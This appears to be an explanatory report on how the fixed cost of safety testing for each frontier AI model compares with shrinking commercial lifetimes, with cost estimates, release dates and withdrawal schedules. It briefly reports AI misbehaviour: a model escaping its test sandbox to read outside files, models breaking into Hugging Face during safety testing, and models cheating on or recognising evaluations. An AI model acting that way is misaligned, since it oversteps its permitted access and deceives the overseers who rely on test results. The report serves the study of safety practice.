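# The fixed cost of safety work on each AI model as commercial lifetimes shrink

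## How short model lifetimes could squeeze safety work

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before selling a new one, the companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, test it for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse harmful requests, attack it to find weak points, and publish the results. Much of this safety work costs about the same whether the model then sells for two years or two months. Developers have lately been replacing models quickly (OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 after a little over three months), so they have less time to recover the cost of testing each one, and testers have less time before the next one arrives. Developers may respond by cutting back on safety work, but that conclusion takes several steps to reach, and the last is the least certain.

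### From training to sale: Claude Fable 5.1

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5.1, an update to a model it had launched in June. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the work behind the launch in more than 200 pages, covering most of Fable 5.1's path from training to customers.

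Anthropic first pretrained the model, a long run in which it learned from a huge body of text and other data. The model's knowledge reaches to June 2026, so Anthropic had at most three months between the newest training data and the launch. Anthropic then used post-training to turn the model into an assistant whose conduct fits the values in the company's "constitution" for Claude. Safety post-training is the part of this stage that shapes how a model behaves, including what it refuses. It changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so a developer cannot simply remove its effects and apply them to another model.

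Along the way, Anthropic saved snapshots of the model. It also had a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Such a version shows testers roughly what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

Anthropic also reported evaluations in seven areas. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic used automated tests and exercises with people. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Four sets of tests measured how well the model could find and exploit software flaws. Others covered harmful requests, in single questions and longer conversations, with separate tests on child safety, self-harm, eating disorders and elections. To assess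 alignment, or whether the model itself behaves as its developer intends, Anthropic ran an automated audit of its behavior, reviewed training records, examined its internal workings and monitored how it behaved when used inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, separately tested how far the model could automate AI research.

One of the seven areas, capabilities, consists largely of scores for coding, office work and science. Anthropic would presumably want those scores for its customers even if nobody worried about safety, so not all 200 pages should count as safety work.

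In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that faults are found before release. Anthropic's staff and outsiders tried to break through the safeguards against cyberattacks. Outside red-teamers also tried prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page. Nobody found a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards). During external testing, though, one partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and reported it.

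Anthropic paired the finished model with misuse classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. This required choices specific to the release. Anthropic kept the biology safeguards of the previous model, Fable 5. For cybersecurity, where Fable 5.1 was more capable, it chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work. It also adjusted these classifiers to raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch.

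The model then went on sale in two forms with identical weights: Fable 5.1 for everyone, and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted organizations. Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). (Tokens are the word fragments developers use to measure usage.) It was Anthropic's newest Fable model for ten weeks. On November 9 the company released Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The release came with another system card. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the card covers a biology exercise with expert teams, tests by METR and by the UK's AI Security Institute, and a behavior audit, all on the new model.

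### What repeats and what carries over

A generation here means a new flagship model that replaces the developer's previous one. Fable 5 began Anthropic's fifth generation, according to the company's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 are point releases, which are smaller updates between generations. Fable 5.1 still went through tests in all seven areas. If every point release requires that much work, the work recurs every ten or twelve weeks, however long the generation lasts.

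Faster turnover affects two kinds of safety spending differently. Fixed per-model cost is spending that each new model needs, however well it sells. Reusable cost is spending on tools, data or methods that serve several models. A single safeguard can involve both. Anthropic carried its biology safeguards over from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, so it did not have to design them again, but it still had to test the new model to judge whether they were enough.

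OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days after Fable 5.1, shows the same mixture. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI said it had tried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on the new model and run new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attack programs. OpenAI can reuse the collection of old jailbreaks, but the new rounds of red-teaming are a fixed cost of Astra.

Reusable tools also become obsolete, so a developer that expects to use one on six models may be able to use it on only two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired two of its prompt-injection tests because recent models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer tell a better model from a worse one. OpenAI built other tests after Astra had finished training.

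Some safety spending fits neither description, because it grows with use. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorized behavior whenever customers have the model use tools. The company said this monitoring has a "significant compute cost". A shorter lifetime reduces that cost along with revenue, so the argument about fixed costs doesn't apply to it.

### The argument in four steps

With these terms the worry comes out as a chain:

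1. Developers must redo much of their safety work for each new model.
2. Each model earns money for fewer months than earlier models did.
3. So the work takes a larger share of each model's revenue, and of the time available for it.
4. So developers do less of it on each model.

The first step holds only if test results for one model, such as Fable 5, are not a reliable guide to the next, such as Fable 5.1. That seems likely when the new model is much more capable or was trained differently, and less likely when a point release changes little. The developer's commitments also matter, since it may have promised to test every model, to test only models that pass some threshold, or to test at set intervals regardless of what it releases. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which cover when or how often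 evaluations take place.

The claim about fewer earning months concerns commercial lifetime, the months during which a model earns a substantial part of its developer's revenue. Flagship tenure, the time from a model's release until the same developer's next flagship replaces it, can easily be calculated from release dates. Commercial lifetime is harder to measure because customers may stay with an old model for months, and its developer may find other uses for it. For example, Anthropic sends many of the cybersecurity questions that Fable 5.2's safeguards flag to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Revenue per model is also partly an accounting convention, because customers who move to the new model bring their spending with them, and the developer pays its testers from one pool of money.

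The step from shorter lifetimes to a larger share is mostly arithmetic. Let F be the fixed per-model cost of safety work, r the model's average revenue per month and L its commercial lifetime in months. The share of revenue that goes to this work is

F / (r × L).

In an invented example, F is $60 million and a model earns $500 million a month. F is 1% of the model's total revenue if it earns for twelve months, and 3% if it earns for only four. The step therefore holds only if F does not fall and r does not rise by enough to make up for the smaller L.

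Shorter lifetimes also increase the share of time that testing takes up. Four weeks of testing is about 8% of the interval between yearly releases, but 40% of the interval between releases ten weeks apart. Testing delays a launch only when it can't run alongside other work. A developer can build tests while the model is still training, but has to wait for the final snapshot before testing it. Faster releases therefore put pressure on the testing window, the days or weeks evaluators have to examine a model before release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers say they now get days instead of weeks. Each extra week also has a cost of delay, the revenue a developer gives up by releasing later.

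Showing that developers will do less safety work also requires a claim about how firms make decisions. If safety work takes 3% of a model's revenue instead of 1%, the higher share alone does not give anyone a reason to cut it.

A company that gives safety a set percentage of revenue would, in the invented example, cut its safety spending on each model by two thirds, and the argument would hold. A company might instead weigh the cost of each test, including delay, against what the test might prevent, such as an accident, a lawsuit or the loss of a large customer. A shorter lifetime would then matter only if it changed that comparison, not because safety took a larger share of revenue. The effect could go either way. A week's delay takes up more of a short sales period, but a faulty model that is soon withdrawn also has fewer months in which to do damage.

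A company might also refuse to release a model until it has passed certain tests. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's list include conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested safeguards. As model lifetimes shrink, a firm that behaves like this loses sales rather than cutting its tests. But the firm usually decides for itself what counts as passing, and could weaken that standard when the delays begin to hurt its business.

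The argument is about safety work per model, which can fall even as the total rises. A developer that does half as much work on each model but releases three times as many models does more safety work in total. Work per model seems the right measure for anyone worried about a dangerous fault slipping through in one particular release.

### Three replies

Revenue per month may grow faster than lifetimes shrink. If the model in the example earned $1.5 billion a month for its four months, safety work's share of revenue would return to 1%. That would solve the money problem, but higher sales would not lengthen the testing window. At best, they would pay for more testers and computing power, which helps only with work that can run in parallel.

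Automation is a more direct answer because it could both lower F and shorten testing. Programs, many of them AI models themselves, can attack a new model, grade its answers and search records of its behavior for problems. The savings depend on whether people can trust the results without redoing much of the work by hand. If the same tools also help developers build the next model sooner, the time between releases may shrink as fast as the testing time.

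The remaining response is to reuse safety work, which moves spending out of F and spreads it over several models. Developers can reuse tools, training methods and carried-over evidence, meaning test results or safety arguments from an earlier model that support a claim about a new one. Faster turnover might make reuse easier if models released ten weeks apart are more alike than models released a year apart. But a developer has to do some testing of the new model to establish that similarity before relying on the old results.

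## What has to be redone for each model, and what it costs

No frontier developer appears to publish what it spends on safety work for a single model. A few items, such as a benchmark run or an unpublished software flaw, have public prices, which are small compared with a leading model's revenue. Staff and computing power probably cost far more. The best public evidence on computing is one company's estimate for one week, so any estimate of the total cost rests mostly on assumptions.

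### Dangerous-capability evaluations

To test for dangerous abilities, developers need the model (often with a helpful-only version), a set of tasks, software that lets the model use tools, and people who can interpret the results. They then have to judge from the scores whether the model has crossed a threshold in their safety policy.

The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) estimates what benchmarks cost to run at April 23, 2025 prices. On GPT-4.5, an expensive OpenAI model, the science questions of GPQA-Diamond cost $81, the hacking tasks of Cybench cost $197, and GAIA Level 3, the hardest tier of a test for AI assistants, cost $1,265. On DeepSeek-R1, a much cheaper Chinese model, GAIA Level 3 cost $9.37. These are customer prices. A developer testing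 its own model pays only for computing power, although chips running tests can't serve customers.

One run is rarely enough, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. To choose the number of repeats, K, Abbas and colleagues first put 100 randomly chosen questions to a model ten times each. They then look for a K at which

E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄).

Here E[σᵢ²] is the average variance among answers to the same question, and Var(x̄) is the variance between the average scores of different questions. Once the left side is much smaller than the right, more repeats add little precision. Ten repeats of GAIA Level 3 on GPT-4.5 would have cost about $12,650, which is still trivial for a frontier developer.

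Labor costs more than running the tests. The same team gives volunteers five weeks to port a published test into its shared collection, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. Volunteers review one another's work and read logs by hand to check that a broken tool hasn't lowered a score. They also investigate if their results differ from the original paper's by more than 5%, which happens fairly often because papers leave out settings. A paid engineer working full time on one test for five weeks, at an assumed $10,000 a week, would cost $50,000, or about as much as 40 runs of GAIA Level 3 on GPT-4.5. Most of that labor is a reusable cost. The runs are a fixed cost of each model, and so is some of the checking, because the team has to repeat its manual tests whenever the code changes.

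Another fixed cost is elicitation, the search for prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability. The best methods differ between models, and nobody can try them all. Abbas and colleagues skip this step to keep comparisons consistent. A developer worried about weapons can't really skip it, because a determined criminal would look for the prompts that work.

Developers can rely on the previous model's result only when it showed a dangerous capability. If Fable 5 could already help a novice make a known weapon, Anthropic can reasonably assume that its successor can too, and keep the safeguards. A finding that the old model could not do something dangerous is weak evidence about a more capable one. Developers therefore have the most to redo when the old model was just below a threshold, because a modest improvement could put the new one above it.

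Some tests need human subjects. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of people a model and another group only ordinary tools, set both the same task, and compare how well they do. The group with the model has to be new each time, because people who have done the task before have learned from it. Researchers might reuse results from the group without the model if the task and the ordinary tools have not changed much. They can also reuse human baselines, which are the scores people achieve on a model's tasks, until the tasks become too easy for models. Testers then need harder tasks and new people to attempt them. Current prices for either kind of study are hard to find.

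Harder tests can also require expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten of them would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran a test. The team could use the same flaws on several models, but only until someone published them, after which a model might look up the answer. One frontier company dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That would save the money, but it seems to mean letting a model probe other people's software during the test.

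### Alignment and behavior tests

To test alignment, developers put the model in many simulated situations, often with another model playing the user, and look for deception, sabotage or reckless use of tools. The tests produce examples and rates, such as how often the model lied under pressure. Developers can reuse the situations for the next model, but the rates apply only to the model tested, since further training can change behavior in ways nobody intended.

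Rare faults make this work expensive because a few runs of each prompt can miss them. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave several models about 90 prompts on safety and security. In the first round, meant to approximate standard practice, each model answered each prompt three times with randomness at its lowest setting. In the second, the models answered the same prompts many more times at three randomness settings. Models with similar scores in the first round could have substantially different failure rates in the second.

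Simple probability shows why. If a model fails on a fraction p of its answers, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model fails 1% of the time, three answers have only about a 3% chance of including a failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below some level p, a tester needs roughly 3/p answers without a failure. Ruling out a rate of one in 100 therefore takes 300 clean answers, and ruling out one in 10,000 takes 30,000. At a hypothetical price of five cents an answer, the longer test costs $1,500. If each try is instead a long task with tools that costs $20, the test costs $600,000. Broadwater cautions that repeated answers may not be fully independent, in which case calculations like these overstate how confident a tester can be.

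Each try costs more with a more capable model because the model takes on longer tasks, but the number of tries needed for a given confidence stays the same. As models become able to do more damage, developers may also tolerate fewer failures and so need to rule out rarer faults.

Better models are also harder to test reliably. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognize them. Testers then have to build more realistic situations and work out whether good behavior would continue outside the test. They also have to contain the model during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. Testers can in principle reuse a secure environment, but it may fail to contain the next model.

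### Human red-teaming

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers for its frontier releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The system cards for GPT-4, GPT-4's image version, DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and o1 all describe this work. Several of these models had abilities that OpenAI's earlier models lacked, such as interpreting pictures or reasoning at length before answering, and each new ability gave attackers new ways to attack the models.

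Red-teamers use expert knowledge and patience to produce a list of attacks that worked. According to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of work on GPT-5 by over 400 outside experts, an average of about 12 hours each. That account doesn't include OpenAI's hourly rates, but at an assumed $200 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $1 million.

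Rerunning old attacks, as OpenAI did on Astra, costs little but can't reveal new weaknesses. The fixed cost is the search for new ones, which tends to take longer as safeguards improve. If red-teamers needed two hours to break an early model and 200 hours to break a later one, ten hours would be a fair test of the early model but nearly worthless for the later one. A developer that tests each model for the same number of hours may therefore be testing less thoroughly each time. Automated attackers can do some of the searching, but people still have to decide which findings matter.

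### Safety post-training and misuse classifiers

For safety post-training, a developer needs example requests, a way to score the model's replies, and written principles for how the model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution. The developer can reuse the principles and much of the data for the next model, but has to repeat the training run.

The run costs more for larger models, because each example takes more computation. It also costs more for models that can do more. A chatbot needs to learn when to refuse a question, while a model that can operate a computer also needs to learn when to stop in the middle of a job.

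Nobody outside the companies can estimate the cost of safety training well, and the companies themselves might struggle to. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests in the same run that trains it to follow instructions and admit uncertainty, which customers want anyway, so an accountant could assign most of the run's cost to safety or almost none of it.

For misuse classifiers, the line between what must be redone for each model and what can be reused is clearer. Developers train them on examples of dangerous and harmless conversations, then choose how suspicious a conversation must look before the classifier blocks it. The right setting for one model may be wrong for the next, because a more capable model does more harm when an attack gets through and because customers use it for different work. Some newer classifiers read the main model's internal signals as well as its text. Developers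 presumably have to refit these classifiers for each new model, whereas a classifier that reads only text could transfer with some tuning.

The cost of running the classifiers, like that of OpenAI's monitoring of Astra, grows with use, so it is not part of the fixed cost per model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of the company's models.

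### Outside evaluators and documentation

An outside evaluator needs access to the model, computing power, and staff at the developer who can answer questions. In return, the developer gets a second opinion and may learn of faults its own staff missed. Access is often poor. Researchers told Axios that they may share a single connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage limit, so they can't run large tests before release. A developer could fix this fairly cheaply by setting aside more capacity, though that would leave less for customers or research.

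Developers do not pay for all of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the test collection that Abbas and colleagues maintain, and the foundation Open Philanthropy supported the coordination of its volunteers. Society therefore spends more on testing a model than the developer does. Organizations also waste effort rerunning one another's tests because they have no trusted shared record of results.

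A full audit goes further than an evaluation because the auditor also checks the company's claims and practices. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible. Firm prices are scarce. As a loose assumption, an audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the strictest level, if that becomes feasible.

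Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They would have auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture at intervals, review major changes such as a new release when they happen, and use automated monitoring for the rest. Under that scheme, only the release reviews are a fixed cost for each model.

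Anthropic is planning something similar. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company said it would embed evaluators from several independent organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. These evaluators would not have to relearn the company's systems for each model. They could also test models during training. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing company Apollo Research, argues that evaluators should do this because a misaligned model can do harm before its release.

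The system card comes last and draws on everything else. Its format can be reused, but each model needs new results, and the people writing the card have to explain any that look odd. The work has grown with the models. According to The AI Downside, when researchers including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru proposed the "model card" in 2019, they had one or two pages in mind. Amodei has written that Anthropic's cards often run to hundreds of pages and take "substantial pre-release effort that we could have spent on pursuing maximal commercial advantage". He has an interest in making the sacrifice look large, but the people who can explain a strange result in a safety test are often people who could be improving the next model, so their time may cost the company more than their salaries suggest.

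### Why frontier testing gets more expensive

The cost of testing frontier AI models has not collapsed, even though AI is quickly getting cheaper. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk that appears to date from 2025, the researcher Ben Cottier says the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. But he also says that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better the more a user spends on running them, so a tester has to spend heavily to learn what the newest one can do at its best.

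The cost of a test is roughly

tasks × repeats × tokens per attempt × price per token.

A given result gets cheaper to produce when tokens cost less or fewer are needed. At the frontier, however, testers keep using more tokens, because the dangerous abilities they worry about show up in long tasks. At April 2025 prices, running GAIA Level 3 on GPT-4.5 cost almost 16 times as much as running the short questions of GPQA-Diamond.

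In an invented case, a developer spends $10,000 testing whether its model can carry out a certain cyberattack. A year later, a cheaper model with the same ability would cost between $11 and $1,100 to test, if Cottier's range applied. But the developer now has a model that might manage an attack twenty times as long. Testing for that could cost $200,000 at the old price per token, so token prices would have to fall 20-fold to bring the cost back to $10,000.

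Cottier roughly guessed that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities would cost "perhaps" millions of dollars a year. Models have since taken on much longer tasks. By July 2026, Axios was reporting that the computing costs of larger security tests were becoming prohibitive for some testers. Developers have far more money than those testers, so high costs may weaken independent checks before they weaken developers' own.

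Falling prices do make it cheaper to rerun old tests, so a developer issuing a minor update can repeat last year's benchmarks for very little to see whether anything has broken. Cottier's point about cheap capability also implies that the expensive tests are more valuable, since an ability that only a well-funded user can afford today may soon be available to almost anyone. A developer that skips them loses some of the time it had to prepare for that.

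### The computing bill at Anthropic

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

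Multiplying the two figures gives a maximum of about $600 million for the quarter. The true figure should be lower, because the $10 billion also pays for serving customers. If we assume research and development took half of it, safety work would have used about $300 million of computing in those three months.

That can't all be the cost of a single release. Much of it presumably went to research that will serve many models, and Anthropic may have been working on several models at once. The week also fell about six weeks before the launch of Fable 5.1, so it may have missed the busiest period of testing. The estimate is most useful as a rough guide to scale. If Anthropic spends hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter on computing for safety, running a $1,265 benchmark adds very little to the total.

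### A cost sheet for one release

The table below gives three estimates in millions of dollars. The low case is a point release that changes little, the middle case is a new flagship, and the high case is a flagship so capable that the existing tests no longer suffice. All three assume that outside experts cost $200 an hour and employees cost $10,000 a week, including overheads.

| Item | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
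|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs | 0.02 | 0.6 | 3.2 | Price per run sourced (April 2025); number of runs assumed |
| Unpublished software flaws | 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | Price range sourced (July 2026); number bought assumed |
| Uplift trials and human baselines | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Assumed: 500, 2,500 or 10,000 hours |
| Outside red-teamers | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Middle hours sourced second hand (GPT-5); other hours and pay assumed |
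| Developer's own staff | 0.8 | 4.8 | 18.0 | Assumed: 80, 480 or 1,800 person-weeks |
| Computing for safety post-training, behavior tests and automated attacks | 3.0 | 15.0 | 60.0 | Assumed: 1%, 5% or 20% of $300 million, itself partly assumed |
| Independent audit | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **4.4** | **22.9** | **88.2** | Mostly assumed |

For the benchmark line, the low case has 20 tests, each run five times at about the price of Cybench on GPT-4.5. The middle case has 50 tests, each run ten times at the price of GAIA Level 3, and the high case repeats those runs on five snapshots of the model. The middle case also includes five software flaws at $75,000 each, and the high case includes 20 at $100,000 each. Staff time covers building and running tests, tuning classifiers and writing the system card.

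The three items with at least a partly sourced price or quantity (benchmark runs, software flaws and outside red-teamers) make up less than a tenth of the total in every case. Staff and computing make up more than 80%. Treating safety post-training as mostly product development could remove much of the computing cost and cut the middle total by more than half. If a leading developer puts 300 people on a launch, that total would rise by a similar amount or more.

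The total also includes some spending that need not be repeated for each model. A developer could reuse the software flaws and human baselines, and some of the staff time goes into tools that will outlast the model. The table leaves out classifiers and monitoring once the model is on sale, and the revenue lost while a finished model waits for its tests.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even the high estimate is about 0.5% of that, and the middle one is less than 0.2%. For a developer with $100 million in quarterly revenue, the middle estimate would be 23% of revenue. A small company can run fewer tests and train a smaller model, but an uplift trial costs it about as much as it costs Anthropic.

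## How long a frontier model earns money

Developers publish revenue for the whole company, if at all, so outsiders can't see what a single model earns or when it stops earning, and have to rely on public dates. People often confuse four measures: how long a model tops a capability ranking, how long until its developer's next release, how long it remains the developer's flagship, and how long until the developer withdraws it from sale. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, the longest of these periods is eight times the shortest.

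| Measure | What ended it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the top of Epoch AI's ranking | GPT-5 Pro, October 7, 2025 | 61 days |
| Interval to the next point release | GPT-5.1, November 13, 2025 | 98 days |
| Flagship tenure | GPT-5.2, December 11, 2025 | 126 days |
| Time on sale | Planned shutdown, December 11, 2026 | 491 days |

### Time at the top of a ranking

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on February 29, 2024. Counting that change, the lead had changed 17 times by the end of June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead since GPT-4's, at 98 days.

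The time a frontier model stays on top fell from a year to seven weeks, but nearly all of that drop happened at once, so it is weaker evidence that lifetimes are shrinking than it appears. The release dates in Epoch AI's September 2026 data give 16 completed leads after GPT-4's, with a median of 47.5 days for the first eight and 48 for the last eight. The next lead, Claude Fable 5's, lasted 84 days, until Anthropic replaced it with Fable 5.1.

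Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by about 0.3 points, although the 90% confidence range for each score is more than six points wide. Epoch AI acknowledges that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically clear increases. Scores can change later because Epoch AI recalculates all of them together as new results arrive.

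How long a model leads may depend on the ranking. In mid-September 2026, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164, which would mean that Fable 5.1 had led for two days. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a rival index, ranked Fable 5.1 first.

A company need not lose anything when its model drops from first place, because the new leader may also be its own. In eight of the 17 changes in first place on Epoch's September list, one OpenAI model overtook another, as when GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5. A model can also stay competitive for months without being the best. According to AIgazine, an analysis by the ranking site LMArena found that leaders kept first place for about 35 days on average, but most took up to five months to fall out of the top five and about seven months to leave the top ten.

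### Flagship tenure and GPT-5's $6 billion

The most detailed public estimate of what a company earns while one model is its flagship is for GPT-5. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that OpenAI's revenue during that period, from August 7 to December 11, 2025, was about $6 billion. They based this on reports that OpenAI's monthly revenue first exceeded $1 billion in July and was about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Steady exponential growth between those figures gives an average of close to $1.5 billion a month for about four months.

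The estimate overstates what GPT-5 earned in those months. It covers everything OpenAI sold, including GPT-4o and every ChatGPT subscription, because the team had no figures for individual models. It also leaves out whatever GPT-5 earned afterward, when software developers could still buy access to it.

The end date is also debatable. Sevilla and colleagues treated GPT-5.2 as a new flagship, despite its point-release name, because it had a later knowledge cutoff and OpenAI had apparently built it on a new architecture. If they had counted GPT-5.1 as the successor instead, GPT-5's tenure would have been 98 days and its revenue a little under $5 billion. If only GPT-6 counts as a successor, the tenure lasted almost 13 months, until September 3, 2026, and the revenue would be about $21 billion even if OpenAI's sales had stayed at their December 2025 level.

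Whether tenures are shrinking also depends on which release counts as a model's successor. If a generation runs from one whole-number version to the next, Epoch AI's release dates give almost 29 months for GPT-4 and 13 for GPT-5. Anthropic's third generation lasted almost 15 months and its fourth under 13. Google's second and third Gemini generations each lasted about 11 months, with the third ending when Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Only OpenAI's generations shortened sharply, and GPT-4's included o1 and o3, which were arguably flagships themselves. OpenAI replaced each of those after about four months, and GPT-5 after a similar time if GPT-5.2 counts as its successor. If all these releases are counted, OpenAI's tenures were already short by early 2025 and did not shrink further that year.

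Sevilla and colleagues attribute GPT-5's short tenure as the flagship to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed it within about three months. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 just over three weeks after Gemini 3 Pro. Even if competition shortened GPT-5's tenure, OpenAI's monthly revenue still rose by roughly 70% between July and December.

### Intervals between releases

Point releases shorten the time between a developer's launches, but not necessarily the length of its model generations. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 Sol, so a new model arrived every eight weeks on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 weeks. This was not clearly faster than before, as OpenAI had released o3-mini, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o3-pro in about the six months before GPT-5.

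Anthropic's releases have sped up more clearly. *Model deprecations*, the company's retirement schedule, sets the earliest retirement date for each current model one year after its release, so it also shows when each model came out. Between February 5 and November 9, 2026, Anthropic launched publicly available models on 12 occasions, or about once every 25 days. From late February to late November 2025, a period of almost the same length, it did so on six occasions.

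Many of the 2026 launches were cheaper models in the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines. Releases in the more expensive Fable line were 84 and then 69 days apart. Counting only Fable releases, rather than every model, therefore roughly triples the apparent time Anthropic's testers have between launches.

Google began releasing its cheaper models more often and its expensive ones less often. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro three months after Gemini 3 Pro, then took almost eight months to release Gemini 4 Argon. Meanwhile, it released four versions of its cheaper Flash model between May and early September 2026, the last three within about six weeks. By August, Epoch AI scored the newest Flash model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 157, above the older Gemini 3.1 Pro at 155. A safety policy that required full tests only for models sold as flagships could therefore leave the developer's most capable model without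 them.

Outside testers who work with several developers face all of these schedules at once. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, counted five releases by four companies in one week of September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

### Withdrawal from sale

Older models stay on sale well after their successors arrive. The table below uses the developers' own dates for withdrawing models from their APIs, the services through which other companies build AI into their software.

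| Model | Released | Withdrawal date | Time on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | July 21, 2025 | 24 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 22, 2027 | 14 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
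| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 1, 2027 | 17 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | March 9, 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 2 months |

These dates are better evidence of shrinking lifetimes than the rankings. Anthropic used to keep large models for about two years and now keeps them for little more than one. OpenAI's newer models also have less time on sale than GPT-4o. But the decline may not continue at Anthropic, which promises in its schedule to keep every current model for at least a year. OpenAI is also limited in how quickly it can withdraw models, because it normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available ones.

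Google withdraws some models much faster, though customers may hardly notice. It withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks but kept the customers by automatically sending their requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google has been slower to withdraw the Gemini 2.5 models. Google Cloud had scheduled their retirement for October 16, 2026, but in September Google said its own API would keep serving them "until further notice" to people who already used them.

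Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number it serves. A developer may therefore retire a model that customers still pay for to free up chips for one that earns more, so withdrawal dates partly reflect a shortage of computing power.

Resellers may stop offering a model before its developer does. *Scheduled for Retirement*, from the IT company T-Systems, gives November 30, 2026 as the last day for Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 on its AI service. Opus 5 had been out for just over four months by then. Anthropic will sell both models until at least mid-2027.

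### How quickly users move on

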